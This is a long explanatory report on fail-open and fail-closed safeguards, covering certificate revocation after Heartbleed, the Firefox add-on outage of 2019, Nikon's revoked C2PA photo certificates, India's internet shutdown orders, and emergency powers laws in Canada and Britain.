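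Revocations reach browsers slowly under both methods. One list from Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority, contained 1,562 revoked certificates in April 2026 and was valid for nine days, so a browser with a stored copy could keep trusting a newly revoked certificate for that long. Online answers are usually valid for several days too.

In the six-step activation chain, the website's owner usually has to detect the theft and decide to revoke. The authority authorises and publishes the revocation, and the browser puts it into effect by refusing the certificate. If browser makers have decided not to check for revocations, the authority's action has no effect. Nobody reverses a revocation, so an authority that revokes a certificate by mistake issues a new one.

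### Heartbleed

On 7 April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption software that many websites use. To test whether a connection was still open, a visitor's computer could send the server a short message and state its length, and the server would send the message back. Vulnerable versions of OpenSSL did not check the stated length. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent about 64,000, and receive whatever lay next to that byte in the server's memory, which sometimes included the website's private key. OpenSSL kept no record of these messages, so website owners could not tell whether anyone had taken their keys.

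The Heartbleed flaw had been in OpenSSL for two years. Owners of affected sites needed to install the corrected software, get a new certificate with a new key, and revoke the old certificate. In *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues used roughly weekly internet scans to measure how many owners of popular sites did so. After three weeks, owners had corrected the software behind about 90 percent of the affected certificates, but had replaced only 27 percent of them and revoked fewer than 13 percent.

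Even owners who replaced a certificate often left the old one usable. In 60 percent of the replacements that Zhang and colleagues attributed to Heartbleed, the owner had not revoked the old certificate. About 4 percent of the new certificates reused the old key, which made the replacement pointless. The curve the researchers fitted to their data levels off with about 83 percent of vulnerable certificates still unrevoked, so more time would probably not have led to many more revocations.

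The delay was mostly due to people rather than technology. About 95 percent of the revocation lists were less than a day old when the researchers downloaded them, so the authorities could have added new entries quickly. Revocations also dropped every weekend. The daily average rose from 29 before Heartbleed to 1,414 afterwards, but much of the increase came from Cloudflare, which revoked more than 19,000 certificates on 16 April. Cloudflare's *The Hidden Costs of Heartbleed* (2014) explained that the company had not acted at once because mass revocation places a heavy burden on the internet's infrastructure.

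Some of the unrevoked certificates would remain valid until 2020. It is unclear how much harm this caused. The researchers had to infer which servers had once been vulnerable, although their method correctly identified 98 percent of a group of servers that an earlier scan had confirmed as vulnerable. A separate study found no evidence that attackers had exploited the flaw before it was announced. After the announcement, however, anyone could have exploited it on servers that had not yet been fixed, and most owners took no precaution against a theft they could not rule out.

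### Why browsers fail open

Faster revocation would have protected fewer people than one might expect, because browsers usually accepted a certificate when the online revocation check got no answer. Browser engineers call this way of failing open "soft-fail". Adam Langley, a Google engineer, defended the choice in *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) on his blog, ImperialViolet.

Browsers' checks for revoked certificates often fail for innocent reasons. Hotel Wi-Fi, for example, may require a guest to log in on a secure page while blocking the check on that page's certificate. If browsers refused every site whose certificate status they could not confirm, an attacker could make many websites unreachable by flooding one certificate authority's servers with traffic.

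Suppose, for illustration, that one revocation check in 1,000 fails by accident and one visit in ten million involves a stolen key. A browser that refused to load a page whenever the check failed would block about 10,000 honest visits for every attack it stopped, and many users would look for a way to turn the check off.

But Langley also thought that checks that fail open were useless for web browsing. To exploit a stolen key, an attacker must first intercept the victim's traffic, perhaps through a fake Wi-Fi network. An attacker in that position can usually block the revocation query too. Langley compared such a check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash" (ImperialViolet, 2012). Each check also slowed browsing, typically by about 0.3 seconds.

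The certificate authorities' trade group, the PKI Consortium (2014), disagreed, citing Heartbleed as proof that revocation matters even when nobody can confirm that a key was stolen. It complained that Google had dropped online checks from Chrome without properly telling users, and that the short list of revoked certificates Chrome used instead was no substitute. It was right about the list, but a longer one on the authority's server doesn't help a user whose attacker can block the query.

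Langley accepted that a revocation check that fails open is still useful for signed programs and documents. Someone who emails a victim a malicious program usually can't control the victim's internet connection, so the query will probably get through. To block it, the attacker would have to do something much harder than send an email.

### What replaced the online query

Chrome's replacement was a list of high-priority revocations that Google compiles daily and sends out in normal browser updates. An attacker would have to block those updates for a long time to keep the list from a user. But the list covers few revocations. APNIC counted only 1,081 entries, fewer than on the single Let's Encrypt list from April 2026. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has worked on a more complete version called CRLite. It compresses 6.7 gigabytes of certificate data into a 1.3-megabyte filter, small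 enough for a browser to store and check without contacting anyone.

Website owners could also choose to fail closed through an option called Must-Staple. A marker in the site's certificate meant that browsers required a recent signed answer from the authority, which the site fetched and attached to the certificate. A very small percentage of Let's Encrypt's subscribers asked for the option, and Let's Encrypt stopped accepting requests for it in May 2025.

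Let's Encrypt switched off its online certificate status (OCSP) service on 6 August 2025. Aas (2025) gave privacy as the main reason in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*. From each query, the authority could see which website someone at a particular internet address was visiting. Let's Encrypt did not keep this information, but it might have done so by accident, or a government might have forced it to. Running the service was also a burden, since it handled about 340 billion queries a month at its peak.

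Other authorities are moving the same way. The CA/Browser Forum, which sets the industry's rules, had already made online queries optional and revocation lists compulsory, according to heise online's *Schedule published*. Google's certificate authority postponed ending these queries until May 2026 because some customers still depended on them, according to Google Trust Services' *October 2025* (2025).

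Authorities are also shortening the lives of certificates, which used to last a year or two. Let's Encrypt is cutting its standard period from 90 days to 45, in line with new industry rules. If revocation fails completely and a thief steals a key at a random moment, the certificate stays valid for half its life on average. That is six months for a one-year certificate, 45 days for a 90-day one and about 22 days for a 45-day one. (The averaging is the same as for hidden faults in backup generators.)

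APNIC doubted that 45-day certificates would help much, because attackers can do their damage within minutes or hours. Renewal also stops a thief only if the owner changes the key, and before Heartbleed, as many as 53 percent of replacement certificates reused the old key. Still, expiry does not depend on anyone noticing the theft or on a revocation message reaching the browser, the two steps that failed in 2014.

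### The Firefox outage of May 2019

Expiry fails closed, so a forgotten date can shut down a system that nobody meant to stop. This happened to Firefox's add-ons, small programs that users install to do things like block advertisements or manage tabs. Since 2015 Firefox had accepted only add-ons signed by Mozilla, because malicious ones had become a serious problem. Nearly all of the more than 15,000 add-ons depended on the same intermediate certificate.

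That certificate expired just after 1 a.m. UTC on 4 May 2019 (6 p.m. on 3 May in California). Firefox checked each user's add-ons about once every 24 hours, at different times for different users, so the failures spread gradually and eventually affected millions of people.

Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019), by Eric Rescorla, then Firefox's chief technology officer, described the repair. Staff first sent out a change that stopped Firefox from rechecking signatures, which protected users whose add-ons still worked. Re-signing every add-on would have taken too long, so engineers made a new intermediate certificate with the same name and public key as the expired one. Existing signatures would become valid again once Firefox received it.

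The root key needed to sign the new certificate was in a secure device kept offline at another location, so an engineer had to drive there. The first few certificates were not quite right, and each attempt took an hour or two to test. Mozilla also had to write an add-on to install the certificate, and its signing service was switched off at the time.

The repair began to go out at 2:44 a.m. in California, less than nine hours after the expiry. It took another six to twelve hours to reach most users, partly because Firefox checked for such updates only every six hours. Most affected users therefore had it within about 15 to 21 hours of the expiry. Some lost data that their add-ons had stored.

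Mozilla could send the repair fastest through a system it had built for running experiments on users' browsers. That system could not reach Firefox on Android phones, or users who had opted out of either the experiments or sending usage data to Mozilla. Some users turned data collection on just to get the repair. Mozilla later promised to delete everything it had collected since 4 May, and it released new versions of Firefox for users the system had not reached. Rescorla, who had opted out of the experiments himself, concluded that people should be able to refuse experiments and still receive emergency repairs.

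Mozilla knew the certificate would expire. Saint-Andre and Miller (2019), in *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report*, found that staff had generated a replacement but nobody had foreseen that existing add-ons would stop working. Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019) traced part of the misunderstanding to an earlier incident, when engineers turned off checks on the certificates of individual add-ons. Some staff were confused about whether Firefox still checked the intermediate certificate. The test plan did not cover expiry or the browser's behavior on future dates. Setting a test computer's clock forward by a few weeks would probably have exposed the fault.

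### Signed photographs and Nikon

Camera makers have begun to use certificates to show where a photograph came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, publishes an open standard for recording the origin and editing history of media files. A camera that follows the standard signs each photograph when it is taken, using a private key and a certificate installed in the camera. Compatible editing software can add a signed record of later changes. Anyone can use a validation tool to check the signatures and see the history. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* can also check that the camera was pointing at a three-dimensional subject and not at a screen.

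Nikon introduced its first C2PA service on 27 August 2025, in a software update for its Z6III camera. It aimed the service mainly at news organisations and other professionals who need their pictures to be trustworthy. Eight days later, the company confirmed a flaw found by the photographer Adam Horshack and suspended the service (Nikon Rumors, *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service*, 2025).

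The flaw involved the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several images into one. Horshack first used it to make the camera sign a photograph taken with a different camera that had no certificate. He later converted an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane into Nikon's file format and got the camera to sign that too. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes the trick and Nikon's response.

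About two weeks after the suspension, Nikon emailed registered users that it would revoke every certificate it had issued for the service. It said the credentials on photographs they had already signed "are no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". This applied to genuine photographs as well as forgeries. Nikon had little choice, because the flaw had been there since the launch and nobody could tell the two apart by checking whether the signature was valid.

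The revocation did not take full effect. A camera deleted its certificate when it next connected to Nikon's online service, but a photographer who stayed offline could keep signing pictures. The validation tools were a bigger problem. The C2PA software could check for revocation, but the available tools did not do so by default, so they still approved Horshack's forgeries. When he forced a tool to run the check, it rejected them. Horshack asked the developers of one widely used tool to turn the check on by default, and said that Nikon had done everything it could. heise online's *Photo news* also reported that other checking sites still accepted the falsified images.

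Nikon's service had not returned by 25 August 2026, almost a year after its launch, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026), and no report of its return has appeared since. Other manufacturers have gone ahead. In May 2026 Canon (2026) began offering news organisations a C2PA system that issues certificates and adds trusted timestamps, which are independently signed records of when a file existed. If someone steals a camera's key, a timestamp can show that a photograph was signed before the theft. Timestamps would not have helped Nikon's early users, because their cameras had the flaw from the first day.

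### Choosing which way to fail

Fail-open suits a system that accidents interrupt far more often than attackers do, as long as attackers can't easily interrupt it. In web browsing, accidents were the far more common cause, but attackers could also interrupt the online query easily, so engineers eventually abandoned it instead of making it stricter. Fail-closed suits a system where accepting a bad signature is worse than an outage. Mozilla had good reason to believe this was true of malicious add-ons, but it had not prepared for an outage that it caused itself.

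An expiry date is a compromise between the two, because the system runs normally until the date and then stops. If a device must keep working through a week without contact with the issuer, whenever that week begins, its certificate must always have at least a week left to run. An issuer that tries to stop the device by refusing to renew the certificate must therefore wait at least a week. A shorter certificate allows a faster stop but leaves less time to repair the issuer's own faults. The same would be true of an expiring licence for an AI chip.

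Mozilla's first response suggests another compromise, an override that keeps the system running while staff repair the fault. The override must work when the normal signing service is down, as Mozilla's did. It also becomes a target for attackers, because anyone who controlled it could switch off signature checks for every user at once.

A browser needs to trust a website's certificate only while the page is open, but a court or newspaper may need to check a photograph decades after the camera's certificate has expired. Validation tools therefore have to accept some expired certificates while rejecting revoked ones, so the revocation check matters more for photographs than for websites. Developers could have tested that check before Nikon's launch by signing a picture, revoking the certificate and loading the file into each tool.

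## Internet shutdown orders in India

India's central and state governments can order phone companies to cut off internet access in an area, usually by switching off mobile data. Officials have done this hundreds of times since 2012. An order has to reach only a few companies, which must obey it, whereas Nikon's certificate revocation had to reach every camera and validation tool. Because these orders work, the doubts are mostly about whether officials use them legitimately.

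### From the telegraph law to the 2024 rules

The Indian Telegraph Act of 1885 let the government stop messages in a public emergency or for public safety, but for most of the Act's history no rules covered network shutdowns. State governments generally based early shutdown orders instead on Section 144 of the criminal procedure code, a broad power to issue urgent orders against disorder, according to *RTI responses provide copies of Internet shutdown orders* (2017) by the Software Freedom Law Centre (SFLC.in), a Delhi non-profit. In September 2015 the Gujarat High Court upheld a mobile internet ban during protests by the Patidar community. Legally India's *The Anatomy of Internet Shutdowns* called the court's order "bizarre".

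The Department of Telecommunications' *Temporary Suspension of Telecom Services (Public Emergency or Public Safety) Rules, 2017* (2017) required shutdown orders to come from the home secretary, the senior civil servant in the central home ministry or a state's home department. If this was unavoidably impossible, an authorised official of joint secretary rank could sign the order instead. That order lapsed unless the home secretary confirmed it within 24 hours, according to the text on CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law. Every order had to give reasons and go to a review committee by the next working day. A 2020 amendment limited each order to 15 days.

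Parliament replaced the 1885 Act with the Telecommunications Act 2023 but kept the old rules in force for the time being (PRS Legislative Research, *Rules and Regulations Review*). The new Act allows a suspension only if there is a public emergency or a public safety interest, and the suspension is "necessary or expedient" on a listed ground such as public order or the security of the state (PRS Legislative Research, *Draft Telecom Rules 2024*). "Expedient" is a low bar. Nobody has to formally declare an emergency first, so there is no declaration for a court to review.

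New suspension rules took effect on 22 November 2024. They left the home secretaries in charge and, SCC Online notes, kept the joint secretary exception with its 24-hour limit. Drishti IAS's *Important Facts For Prelims* lists the other main conditions: no order may exceed 15 days, officials must publish each order with its reasons, area and duration, and a committee must review it within five days.

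Under the draft of those rules, the central committee consisted of the cabinet secretary and the secretaries for legal affairs and telecommunications, according to Business Standard's *DoT's new telecom act rules explained*. The committee could overturn an unlawful order. The Internet Freedom Foundation objected in *A Draft to Disconnect* (2024) that officials would be judging orders from their own branch of government, and that the committee would hear from the authority behind an order but not from anyone the order had cut off.

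The Internet Society's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025* found that 70.8 percent of shutdowns worldwide lasted a day or less. If Indian shutdowns are similar, most end before a five-day review is due, and many could begin and end under a joint secretary's order that no one has confirmed. The 15-day limit also does little to prevent long shutdowns, because it applies to each order and officials can issue another. In Manipur in 2023, successive orders kept mobile internet off for most of seven months.

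### How many shutdowns

India's official record is poor. A parliamentary committee on information technology reported in December 2021 that neither the home ministry nor the telecommunications department kept records of shutdowns, so the available counts come from campaigners. These are the figures that the two main trackers first published:

| Year | Access Now | SFLC.in |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 134 | 134 |
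| 2020 | 109 | 83 |
| 2022 | 84 | more than 75 |
| 2023 | 116 | 96 |
| 2024 | 84 | 60 |

SFLC.in's tracker began with three shutdowns in 2012, according to FactChecker's *Internet Shutdowns In India Increases 27 Times Since 2012*. In Access Now's annual report, *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, Rosson and Anthonio (2026) counted 65 shutdowns in India in 2025, out of 313 worldwide. That was India's lowest total since 2017, according to Vision IAS's *India recorded 65 internet shutdowns in 2025, highest among democracies* (2026), but the second highest of any country, after Myanmar's 95.

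The trackers use different evidence. Global Voices' *India's internet shutdown crisis* (2025) describes SFLC.in as relying on national and regional newspapers and on reports from users. Access Now adds technical measurements and information from a coalition of more than 366 organisations, and revises past years when new evidence appears. The Internet Society's count is lower than either. It recorded 916 shutdowns worldwide from 2019 to 2025, nearly half of them in India (about 65 a year). Counts also depend on whether a tracker treats a chain of renewed orders as one shutdown or several.

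A simple count gives a four-hour shutdown the same weight as one that lasts for months, so SFLC.in's *Let The Net Work 2.0* also adds up the hours. It reports 6,841 hours in 2023, an average of about 71 per shutdown, and 3,381 hours in 2024, an average of about 56. Five states accounted for 86 percent of the 2023 total. Jammu and Kashmir had just over half of all Indian shutdowns between 2016 and 2025, according to Business Standard's *Datanomics* (2026).

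### From unrest to examinations

The first shutdown that SFLC.in recorded took place in Jammu and Kashmir on 26 January 2012, India's Republic Day (*Let The Net Work*). Officials soon made a habit of ordering shutdowns before anything had happened. IndiaSpend's *100 Internet Shutdowns In A Year Not A Good Sign* reported that SFLC.in classed about 62 percent of the 381 shutdowns it had recorded up to early January 2020 as preventive. Access Now's report on 2023 called shutdowns "a near-default response to crises", as quoted in Newslaundry's *116 shutdowns in 2023* (2024).

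Some states then began using shutdown orders when there was no unrest. In February 2016 Gujarat switched off mobile internet for four hours to prevent cheating in a recruitment exam for revenue accountants. Rajasthan did the same in many districts in September 2021 for a teachers' exam with more than a million candidates. The paper leaked anyway because someone had stolen it before the exam, and the state later cancelled part of the results. Assam suspended mobile data for recruitment exams in 2022 and again in 2024.

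Shutting down the internet to prevent exam cheating fits the definition of mission creep. Exams are scheduled months ahead, and staff can search candidates for phones at the door. A state could still argue that a leaked paper leads to riots, or that cheating is a crime and the law allows suspensions to prevent incitement to crime. When Jharkhand cut off the internet for a civil service exam in September 2024, the state's High Court ordered it to restore service and forbade further exam shutdowns without the court's permission.

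Protests and communal violence, rather than exams, were the main reasons for India's large number of shutdowns in 2025. Protests accounted for 47 percent, up from 8 percent in 2021, and communal violence for 24 percent, up from 6 percent, according to Business Standard.

### Kashmir

On the night of 4 August 2019, the authorities cut off mobile phones, landlines and the internet in the Kashmir valley. The next day the central government ended the special constitutional status of Jammu and Kashmir. Service returned in stages over 18 months:

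| Date | Service restored |
|---|---|
| August and September 2019 | Landlines, one area at a time |
| 14 October 2019 | Calls on contract mobile phones |
| 25 January 2020 | Slow 2G mobile internet, limited to about 300 approved websites |
| 4 March 2020 | All websites, still at 2G speed |
| 16 August 2020 | Fast 4G mobile internet in two districts |
| 5 February 2021 | 4G everywhere |

People in Kashmir therefore spent the first year of the pandemic with mobile connections too slow for a video lesson or consultation.

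Anuradha Bhasin, executive editor of the *Kashmir Times*, challenged the restrictions because her newspaper could not publish normally. The Supreme Court decided *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* on 10 January 2020. It did not rule on whether people have a right to internet access as such, but held that the constitution protects speech and trade carried on over the internet. Officials must therefore publish shutdown orders so that people can challenge them. An order must be proportionate, which means officials have to consider whether something less drastic would do. The court also required the review committee to look at continuing restrictions again every seven working days, and held that no suspension can be indefinite. (The 2017 rules had set no maximum, as the Internet Freedom Foundation points out, and the 15-day limit followed ten months after the judgment.)

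The judgment did not restore anyone's connection. The court told officials to review their own shutdown orders, even though they had failed to produce all of those orders in court. In May 2020 the court declined to restore 4G and referred the question to a special committee chaired by the Union home secretary, who can also order shutdowns.

### Whether officials complied

A parliamentary committee found in 2021 that the government had no proof that shutdowns worked and had not studied the question. It recommended a study, central records of shutdowns, review committees with members from outside the civil service, and blocking particular services instead of the whole internet. The 2024 rules made publishing shutdown orders a regulatory requirement but left review to officials. Earlier that year, the Supreme Court had to tell Jammu and Kashmir to publish its review orders too.

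On 20 July 2026 the central government cut mobile internet around Jantar Mantar, a protest site near Parliament in Delhi. A new movement called the Cockroach Janta Party was demanding the education minister's resignation over alleged exam irregularities. The Internet Freedom Foundation complained that officials had not published the order (Hindustan Times, *Govt ordered mobile internet shutdown till 6 pm around Jantar Mantar*, 2026). By 24 July the government had issued its sixth suspension order (Hindustan Times, *In sixth order, govt extends mobile internet suspension till midnight*, 2026), and protesters were looking for other ways to communicate (Hindustan Times, *Delhi sees its longest internet shutdown during students protest*, 2026). The Delhi High Court agreed to hear an urgent challenge, but the petitioner withdrew it on 27 July (Thapliyal, *Delhi High Court Allows Withdrawal Of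 PIL Challenging Internet Shutdown*, 2026).

The same movement called a protest for 10 October, this time against the chief election commissioner. The government suspended mobile internet within four kilometres of Raisina Hill, the seat of government, for 24 hours from 10 p.m. the night before. The suspension covered about 50 square kilometres. A further order covered the areas within 500 metres of eight other sites, according to Hindustan Times' *Not just Jantar Mantar, internet suspended at 8 other locations* (2026).

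This time the Supreme Court reacted within a day. At a special Sunday hearing on 11 October, it directed that internet services in Delhi remain undisturbed, according to IANS's *SC directs normal Metro, rail services, uninterrupted internet in Delhi* (2026). It also issued a contempt notice to the Union home secretary, Govind Mohan, and two other officials. The notice concerned an earlier order about trains and metro stations, not the internet, as Roy reports in *Prima facie contempt case made out over Delhi Metro restrictions during protests*. Mohan apologised unconditionally but still defended the shutdown, according to Open Magazine's *Delhi protest* (2026).

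### The government's case, and the evidence

IANS's *Govt defends Oct 10 Delhi internet shutdown before SC* (2026) reports the government's defence of the October shutdown. The police had asked for the shutdown because the organisers planned to go ahead without permission, and because of what had happened on 20 July. The government called it proportionate because it covered a limited area for a single day, and asked the Supreme Court to allow future suspensions that comply with the law.

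A more general argument for shutdowns is that police have only minutes to respond to a rumour and can't read encrypted messages. Rumours on messaging services have led to killings in India, notably in 2018, when mobs attacked strangers they took for child kidnappers. After the Kashmir shutdown, the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, asked how he could cut off militants while leaving everyone else connected.

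This is a serious argument for a short local shutdown when a mob is already gathering, but a weaker one for the October shutdown, which began the night before the protest. An unauthorised march is a reason to send police, but not by itself a reason to think that cutting off everyone's phones would keep the peace. A shutdown also stops people from checking rumours or calling for help online.

The best-known attempt to measure the effect is a 2019 study by Jan Rydzak, then at Stanford University, which compared daily records of protests and shutdowns across India's states and territories in 2016. Violent protest tended to increase during shutdowns, while the results for peaceful protest were less clear. Rydzak argued that losing communications harms peaceful protest more because it needs more coordination than rioting.

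The study doesn't show that shutdowns cause violence. Officials cut off the internet where they expect trouble, so shutdowns and violence would occur together even if shutdowns had no effect. Following each protest day by day reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The data also cover only one year and depend on news reports, which are harder to file during a shutdown. Still, the study doesn't support the claim that shutdowns calm protests, and the government has not produced a better study.

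Estimates of the shutdowns' economic cost are rough. The research firm Top10VPN put India's losses at $1.3 billion for 2019, according to IndiaSpend, and Namma KPSC's *Internet Shutdowns* (2026) gives about $323 million for 2024. Top10VPN assumes that a region loses a share of its economic output for each hour offline, so its estimates can count postponed work as lost and leave out lasting damage to businesses. The Kashmir Chamber of Commerce and Industry estimated losses of about $2.5 billion in the valley in the last months of 2019, nearly twice Top10VPN's figure for the whole country that year. The Chamber's estimate included the effects of curfews and came from the businesses affected.

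Each hour offline probably does more harm now that people rely on their phones. During a shutdown in the city of Bareilly in October 2025, card and QR-code payments failed, and visitors to festival fairs went home without eating because they no longer carried cash, according to a news report collected by SFLC.in.

### Why overuse was easy

A home secretary who allows a protest to turn into a riot can expect blame, while the harm from a shutdown falls on shopkeepers, patients and students. Ordering a shutdown is therefore the safer choice for officials' careers, even if they doubt it will help. The US trading halt avoids this problem because no official decides when to use it.

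Shutdowns are also technically easy. Three private companies, Airtel, Jio and Vodafone Idea, carry most of India's mobile traffic, and each has staff who receive government orders. The companies can switch off mobile data around a single protest site, which limits the harm but also makes a shutdown easier to justify. An order to a few AI companies or cloud providers would be just as easy to send.

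An Indian home secretary can disconnect a whole state without a judge's prior approval, which an American wiretap on a single phone normally requires. The committee that reviews the order consists of other officials. The rules set no penalty for an official who issues an unlawful order or fails to publish it. The contempt case over the October protest came closer than most to holding a home secretary personally responsible, and it arose only because the court had already issued an order about the trains.

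## Emergency laws in Canada, Britain and the United States

An Indian official who orders an internet shutdown answers mainly to a committee of other officials. The general emergency laws of Canada and Britain have much stricter safeguards, including early votes in parliament and automatic expiry after 30 days. Canada's government has used its law once, in 2022, and two courts have since ruled that use unlawful. British ministers have never used theirs, even during the COVID-19 pandemic. The United States has a looser law for economic emergencies, which President Trump stretched in 2025 to tax imports from almost every country.

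### What Canada's Emergencies Act requires

The Emergencies Act of 1988 replaced the War Measures Act, which Canadian governments had used in both world wars and in October 1970, after Quebec separatists kidnapped a British diplomat and a provincial minister. Police then arrested nearly 500 people under the old law and never charged most of them. Parliament defined the terms of the new law narrowly to prevent such abuses, as the Federal Court of Appeal (2026) explained in the summary of its ruling on the 2022 emergency.

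To declare a public order emergency, the cabinet needs reasonable grounds to believe that a national emergency exists and that it arises from a threat to the security of Canada. A national emergency is an urgent, critical and temporary situation that seriously endangers Canadians or the country's sovereignty, and that no other Canadian law can deal with effectively. The Act takes its definition of a security threat from the law that governs CSIS, the national intelligence service. The part of that definition at issue in 2022 requires "serious violence" to people or property, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association, et al*.

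The government has seven sitting days to ask both Houses of Parliament to confirm the declaration, and a vote against it in either House ends the emergency. A declaration expires after 30 days unless Parliament agrees to extend it. People who suffer losses because of the measures can claim compensation. The government must open an inquiry within 60 days of the end of the emergency, and the inquiry must report to Parliament within 360 days.

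### Nine days in February 2022

For about three weeks in early 2022, protesters filled downtown Ottawa, many of them in large trucks that blocked the streets around Parliament. They called themselves the Freedom Convoy, and many objected to COVID-19 restrictions. Other trucks jammed border crossings, including those at Windsor, Ontario, and Coutts, Alberta.

The government declared a public order emergency on 14 February. According to The Canadian Press' *Lower courts’ reasoning ‘neuters’ Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026), the declaration allowed the government to ban public assemblies, secure particular places, forbid people to support the protesters and direct banks to freeze assets. Banks froze about 280 accounts holding roughly C$8 million. They did so without a judge's approval, which the Canadian Constitution Foundation, one of the groups that later sued, complained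 about in *Carney government asks Supreme Court of Canada to overturn Emergencies Act ruling*. The police supplied some names, but each bank also had to work out whether any of its customers were taking part in a banned protest.

The House of Commons confirmed the emergency by 185 votes to 151 on 21 February. The government ended it two days later, while the Senate was still debating, so the powers lasted nine days.

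Police cleared the Ottawa protest within a week of the declaration, but it is hard to say how much the Act helped. Tow-truck operators had been refusing to move the protesters' vehicles, and the emergency regulations let the government compel them. But police had reopened the Windsor crossing the day before the declaration, using a court injunction and their ordinary powers, and the Coutts blockade broke up after arrests under ordinary criminal law.

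### An inquiry and two courts disagree

The mandatory inquiry, led by the judge Paul Rouleau, reported in February 2023 that the government had met the Act's very high threshold. Rouleau added that he had not reached this conclusion easily and that reasonable people could disagree with it.

In January 2024, Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that there had been no national emergency to justify using the Emergencies Act. Three appeal judges unanimously upheld his ruling in January 2026 and said the protests "fell well short of a threat to national security".

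Much of the dispute was over the meaning of "serious violence". CSIS had told ministers that the protests did not meet the definition in the CSIS Act. Rouleau accepted that the cabinet could consider more information than an intelligence service does and reach a different view. The courts applied the definition more strictly and found that economic damage from the border blockades did not meet it. The Federal Court of Appeal also found that the government had not shown existing laws to be inadequate, which is consistent with what happened at Windsor and Coutts.

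The courts also found two breaches of Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The regulations violated freedom of expression by making it a crime to join the banned protests, even peacefully. The order to the banks violated the right against unreasonable searches because it made them report, without a warrant or any set procedure, property they had "reason to believe" belonged to a protester. The Federal Court of Appeal called the way the government carried out the order "ad hoc and fraught with confusion".

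The government argues that the judges used hindsight and decided for themselves whether an emergency existed, when they should have asked whether officials acted reasonably on the information they had at the time. It warns that this approach "neuters the Act" for future crises. Mosley had some sympathy for the ministers, and wrote that he might have agreed with them if he had been at their table. The government's complaint is somewhat persuasive when judges assess how dangerous a protest looked, but much less so when they interpret "serious violence", because ministers can check a legal definition during a crisis as well as after it. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association, which brought one of the cases, said more bluntly that legal thresholds "do not bend, much less break, in exigent circumstances" (JURIST, *Canada appeals court finds 2022 Emergencies Act invocation unreasonable*, 2026).

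On 22 October 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the government's appeal, along with cross-appeals by two civil liberties groups. The court's timetable in *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) runs to May 2027 and does not yet include a hearing date. The final ruling will therefore come more than five years after the nine-day emergency.

Even so, the two rulings are unusual. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026), a post on a legal scholar's blog, points out that courts in countries with a British legal tradition have normally deferred to governments that declare emergencies.

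### Britain's triple lock

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets British ministers make emergency regulations for the whole United Kingdom without asking Parliament first. Government guidance reserves the Act for catastrophes, such as an industrial accident on the scale of Chernobyl, according to the Institute for Government's *Government emergency powers and coronavirus*.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* describes three tests, known as the triple lock, that ministers must first pass. An emergency must have happened, be under way or be about to happen. The new powers must be necessary because existing laws would be too slow or ineffective. The need for them must also be urgent, and under the guidance, this means ministers can't use the Act if they have time to rush a bill through Parliament.

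The time limits are just as strict. Regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days even with approval. Ministers who still need them must then make new ones and win new votes, so a measure that lasted a year would need about a dozen rounds of approval. If Parliament is in recess, it must return within five days. Members can also amend these regulations, whereas they can only accept or reject those made under public health law.

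### Why ministers used other laws in 2020

In early February 2020, officials began preparing a coronavirus bill from a draft that came out of a 2016 influenza exercise. On 2 March, COBR, the government's crisis committee, decided that it could not use the 2004 Act because there was still time to pass the bill. Ministers introduced the bill on 19 March. Both Houses passed it in three sitting days, and it became law on 25 March.

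The new law contained no specific power to impose a lockdown. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, had announced one on 23 March, and it took legal effect on 26 March through regulations under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984. In urgent cases, the 1984 Act lets ministers make regulations first and gives Parliament 28 days to approve them, not counting long recesses. Parliament had just gone into its Easter recess, and the Commons did not vote on the regulations until 4 May. Under the 2004 Act, members would have had to return within days.

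Critics suspected at the time that ministers had avoided the 2004 Act because it would have exposed them to more scrutiny. Lent (2020) raised this possibility in June of that year in *We have special legislation to cope with crises like Covid*. Moosavian, a law lecturer at Leeds, argued that the 2004 Act was the most suitable of the available laws and that the reasons for not using it "should not be tolerated".

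Ministers had legal reasons for not using the Civil Contingencies Act. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the unit that advised them on emergencies, set these out in a memo of 27 February 2020, which appears in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Covid-19 and the Civil Contingencies Act (2004)* (2025). According to the memo, the pandemic was a "rising tide" event that would give about eight weeks' notice of its peak, so it might fail the Act's urgency test. A court could then strike down the regulations in the middle of the outbreak, and nobody knew how judges would interpret a law that no government had ever used.

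The case against using the 2004 Act for the lockdown itself was arguably stronger still. If the 1984 law already allowed a lockdown, existing law was sufficient and the 2004 Act's necessity test was not met. Some lawyers doubted that the 1984 law allowed one, but the Court of Appeal in London rejected a challenge on that point in December 2020.

The same documents show that the prospect of parliamentary scrutiny also counted against using the Act. The memo's opening summary gives the legal risk first, then warns of "substantial and repeated Parliamentary scrutiny". Johnson's briefing for the 2 March meeting said that using the Act "would undoubtedly signal lack of grip". Matt Hancock, then health secretary, later told the inquiry that the Act was unsuitable partly because ministers could use it for only 30 days. That was misleading, since they could have renewed the regulations with Parliament's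 approval.

The governments of Scotland and Wales had a separate reason to prefer public health law, which let each nation set its own rules. An independent commission on public health emergencies also concluded that the 2004 Act was not a generally suitable tool, in a report published by the Bingham Centre, a London research institute for the rule of law. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry reached no firm view on which law would have been better.

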